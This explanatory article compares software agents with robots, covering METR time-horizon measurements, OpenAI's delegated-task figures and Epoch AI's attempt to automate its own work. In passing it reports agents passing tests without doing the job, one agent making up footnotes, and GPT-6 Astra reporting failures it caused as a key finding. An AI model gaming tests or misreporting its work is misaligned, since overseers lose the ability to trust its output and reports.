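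The comparison between a robot cell and a software repository fails first on cost. Engineers build a cell for one pin and one housing, whereas programmers have already written a repository's tests for their own use, and an agent can attempt any change to the program without new equipment. In that respect a repository is more like Amazon's warehouses, where the shelves stay the same and the goods vary.

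Software tests are also a less complete check of success than seeing whether a pin is in its hole, because they cover only what their authors thought of. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions. An agent can also find a way to pass a test without doing the job.

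Agents have had more trouble outside the repository. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho asked two agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. One tried to copy the text a screenful at a time. The other moved the main text but made up the footnotes. Web pages, like kitchens, are designed for people. Ho cites a finding that the tasks agents could complete by looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than the task lengths in their headline figures. That gap may have narrowed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task. An earlier OpenAI model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

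### How long a task can an agent complete?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", which measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to do it. The agent usually works several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then makes six attempts at every task. Software and human reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

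P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^k)

where *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time, *T* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *T* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is T × 4^(−1/k), which is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls it the more useful number for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

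| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figure in the last row, which comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026. METR published the 50-minute and 40-hour figures 20 months apart. That increase is 5.6 doublings, so the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, the same rate Faisal gives.

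The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That easier jump can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

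Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or more, and by May 2026 METR was warning that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

### Do errors multiply in software too?

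If an agent's steps succeeded or failed independently, and a task twice as long had twice as many steps, doubling the length would square the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough test of this with data on work that its researchers handed to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
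|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are the shares that agents completed with nobody stepping in. Squaring 46% gives 21%, well below the 35% that OpenAI found, and the March figures show the same pattern. Errors add up over longer tasks, but more slowly than the chain formula predicts. One likely reason is that agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes. Failures also cluster in particular tasks. On METR's tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Researchers may also skew the figures by keeping the long tasks that suit agents least for themselves.

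If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, shortening the tasks will also raise it only slowly. Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the ranges, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes. A person who wants an agent to succeed four times in five would have to give it tasks of about 16 minutes or less.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar result and concludes that the famous charts mislead. Naam converts models' scores on an index of benchmarks into METR-style time horizons at 80% success. These are 33 times as long as the same models' horizons in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best model available on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

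Some of this gap comes from how people measure time. METR counts the hours a task would take a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. If OpenAI counts the hours of its own researchers, who know the code well, two of its hours could equal a newcomer's whole day. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If one in six delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 96% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Neither point seems large enough to explain a factor of 33, and METR finds that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when software scores it.

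There is almost no evidence on what software agents can do with reliability above 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The robots that fold towels for paying customers succeed about 99% of the time on a job that takes a minute or so. METR's headline figure is for 50% reliability on a job that takes a week, so it resembles a good laboratory demonstration more than a product.

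### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested dependable use more directly. In a first round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from the organisation's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they apply to people.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They argue that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding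 about the models it was testing. Robots make the same kind of mistake when they report success with the cubes still on the lid.

The second round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

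"None on any task" slightly understates the models' ability. Before the October results, Epoch AI had removed a task of making simple charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always show AI failing at the remaining tasks. The trial also covers one small research organisation, whose work involves more judgement than many office jobs.

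Still, the sources agree on where models do well. Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But clearly defined tasks can still be hard. At OpenAI, agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

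### Copies, trials and training data

Several bottlenecks in robotics hardly affect software, most clearly production. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper-bound estimate that the world could soon run nearly 2 billion agents if they used cheap models. Humanoid makers shipped about 38,000 robots in the first nine months of 2026. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, but Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

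Software trials also take much less time and labor. METR's evaluation of one model takes about 1,000 runs, which in theory could finish in a day, though repairs and checks for cheating extend it to a week or two. In a robot laboratory, someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, while a computer restores the starting point by copying files. This makes reliability easier to measure and improve.

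Most mistakes in a private copy of files can be undone, but mistakes that reach other people often can't. While one of Ho's agents struggled with the footnotes, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could step in, as a helper beside a robot could.

The comparison with robots is least clear-cut for data. Programming agents have an enormous stock of code to learn from and tests to check their work. But reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. For such work, software agents are short of useful feedback, much as robots are.

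### Are robots a good reference class?

People who forecast software agents by analogy with robots would have expected slow progress, but the length of tasks these agents can complete has grown much faster than that. Even forecasters who extended the trend guessed too low. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year agents would have a 50% horizon (the length of task they complete half the time) of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered this much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, though it solved only four reliably. By November the horizon was already near the top of the January range.

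This evidence doesn't refute Brooks's ten-year rule, because the length of task that agents complete 50% of the time is a poor guide to when they will reach the 99.9% reliability that the rule requires. But the success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so reliability is improving quickly too.

The robots of 2026 also belong in a different reference class from those of 2010. Their best scores on some tests have risen several-fold within months, so the earlier decades of slow progress may no longer be a good basis for forecasting progress in robotics.

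In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) suggests a better way to choose a comparison. He finds that extending past trends works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some degree. For tasks it can't do at all, he recommends asking what makes them difficult, such as how much training data exists and how hard it is to get feedback. To show the risk of judging by present abilities, he reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, which includes none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming and answering questions. His method is hard to turn into dates, though. His own estimate of when AI might match people assumes a range of at least 15 orders of magnitude for the computing needed to find the right algorithm.

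The history of robot manipulation is a poor guide to forecasting AI progress in programming, where examples are plentiful and work can be checked quickly. It is more useful for planning research or managing a project, where feedback is slow and a plausible mistake can go unnoticed for months.

### Agents that direct people or machines

Some agents that act only through software still depend on people or machines to do physical work. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* observes that in building a robot to beat chess grandmasters, moving the pieces is harder than choosing the moves. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person moved the pieces for it.

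An agent could direct human workers in much the same way, for example by telling someone through a phone which cable to connect next. The worker provides hands and a sense of touch, and can object to an instruction that makes no sense. Such a service could spread as fast as software does, long before robots can wire a house. Unlike a robot, though, it would still need a person's time for each job. If, hypothetically, it let someone paid $20 an hour work as fast as an electrician paid $40, the labour cost would halve but the hours would stay the same. Waymo already has a small version of this arrangement, in which people close the doors that passengers leave open.

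Amdahl's law limits how much an agent can speed up laboratory work. Suppose a chemist spends two days planning an experiment and analysing the results, and the reaction and measurements take five. An agent that does the chemist's part in an hour cuts the cycle from seven days to about five, a speed-up of only 1.4. Mistakes are also more serious than they are on a computer. GPT-6 Astra's faulty setting spoiled 22% of the runs in its pilot experiment, but Epoch AI could have run them again. In a chemistry laboratory, the same error would use up materials and another five days.

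AI research is partly a mixed case, because its experiments need expensive chips and can run for weeks. OpenAI says its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.
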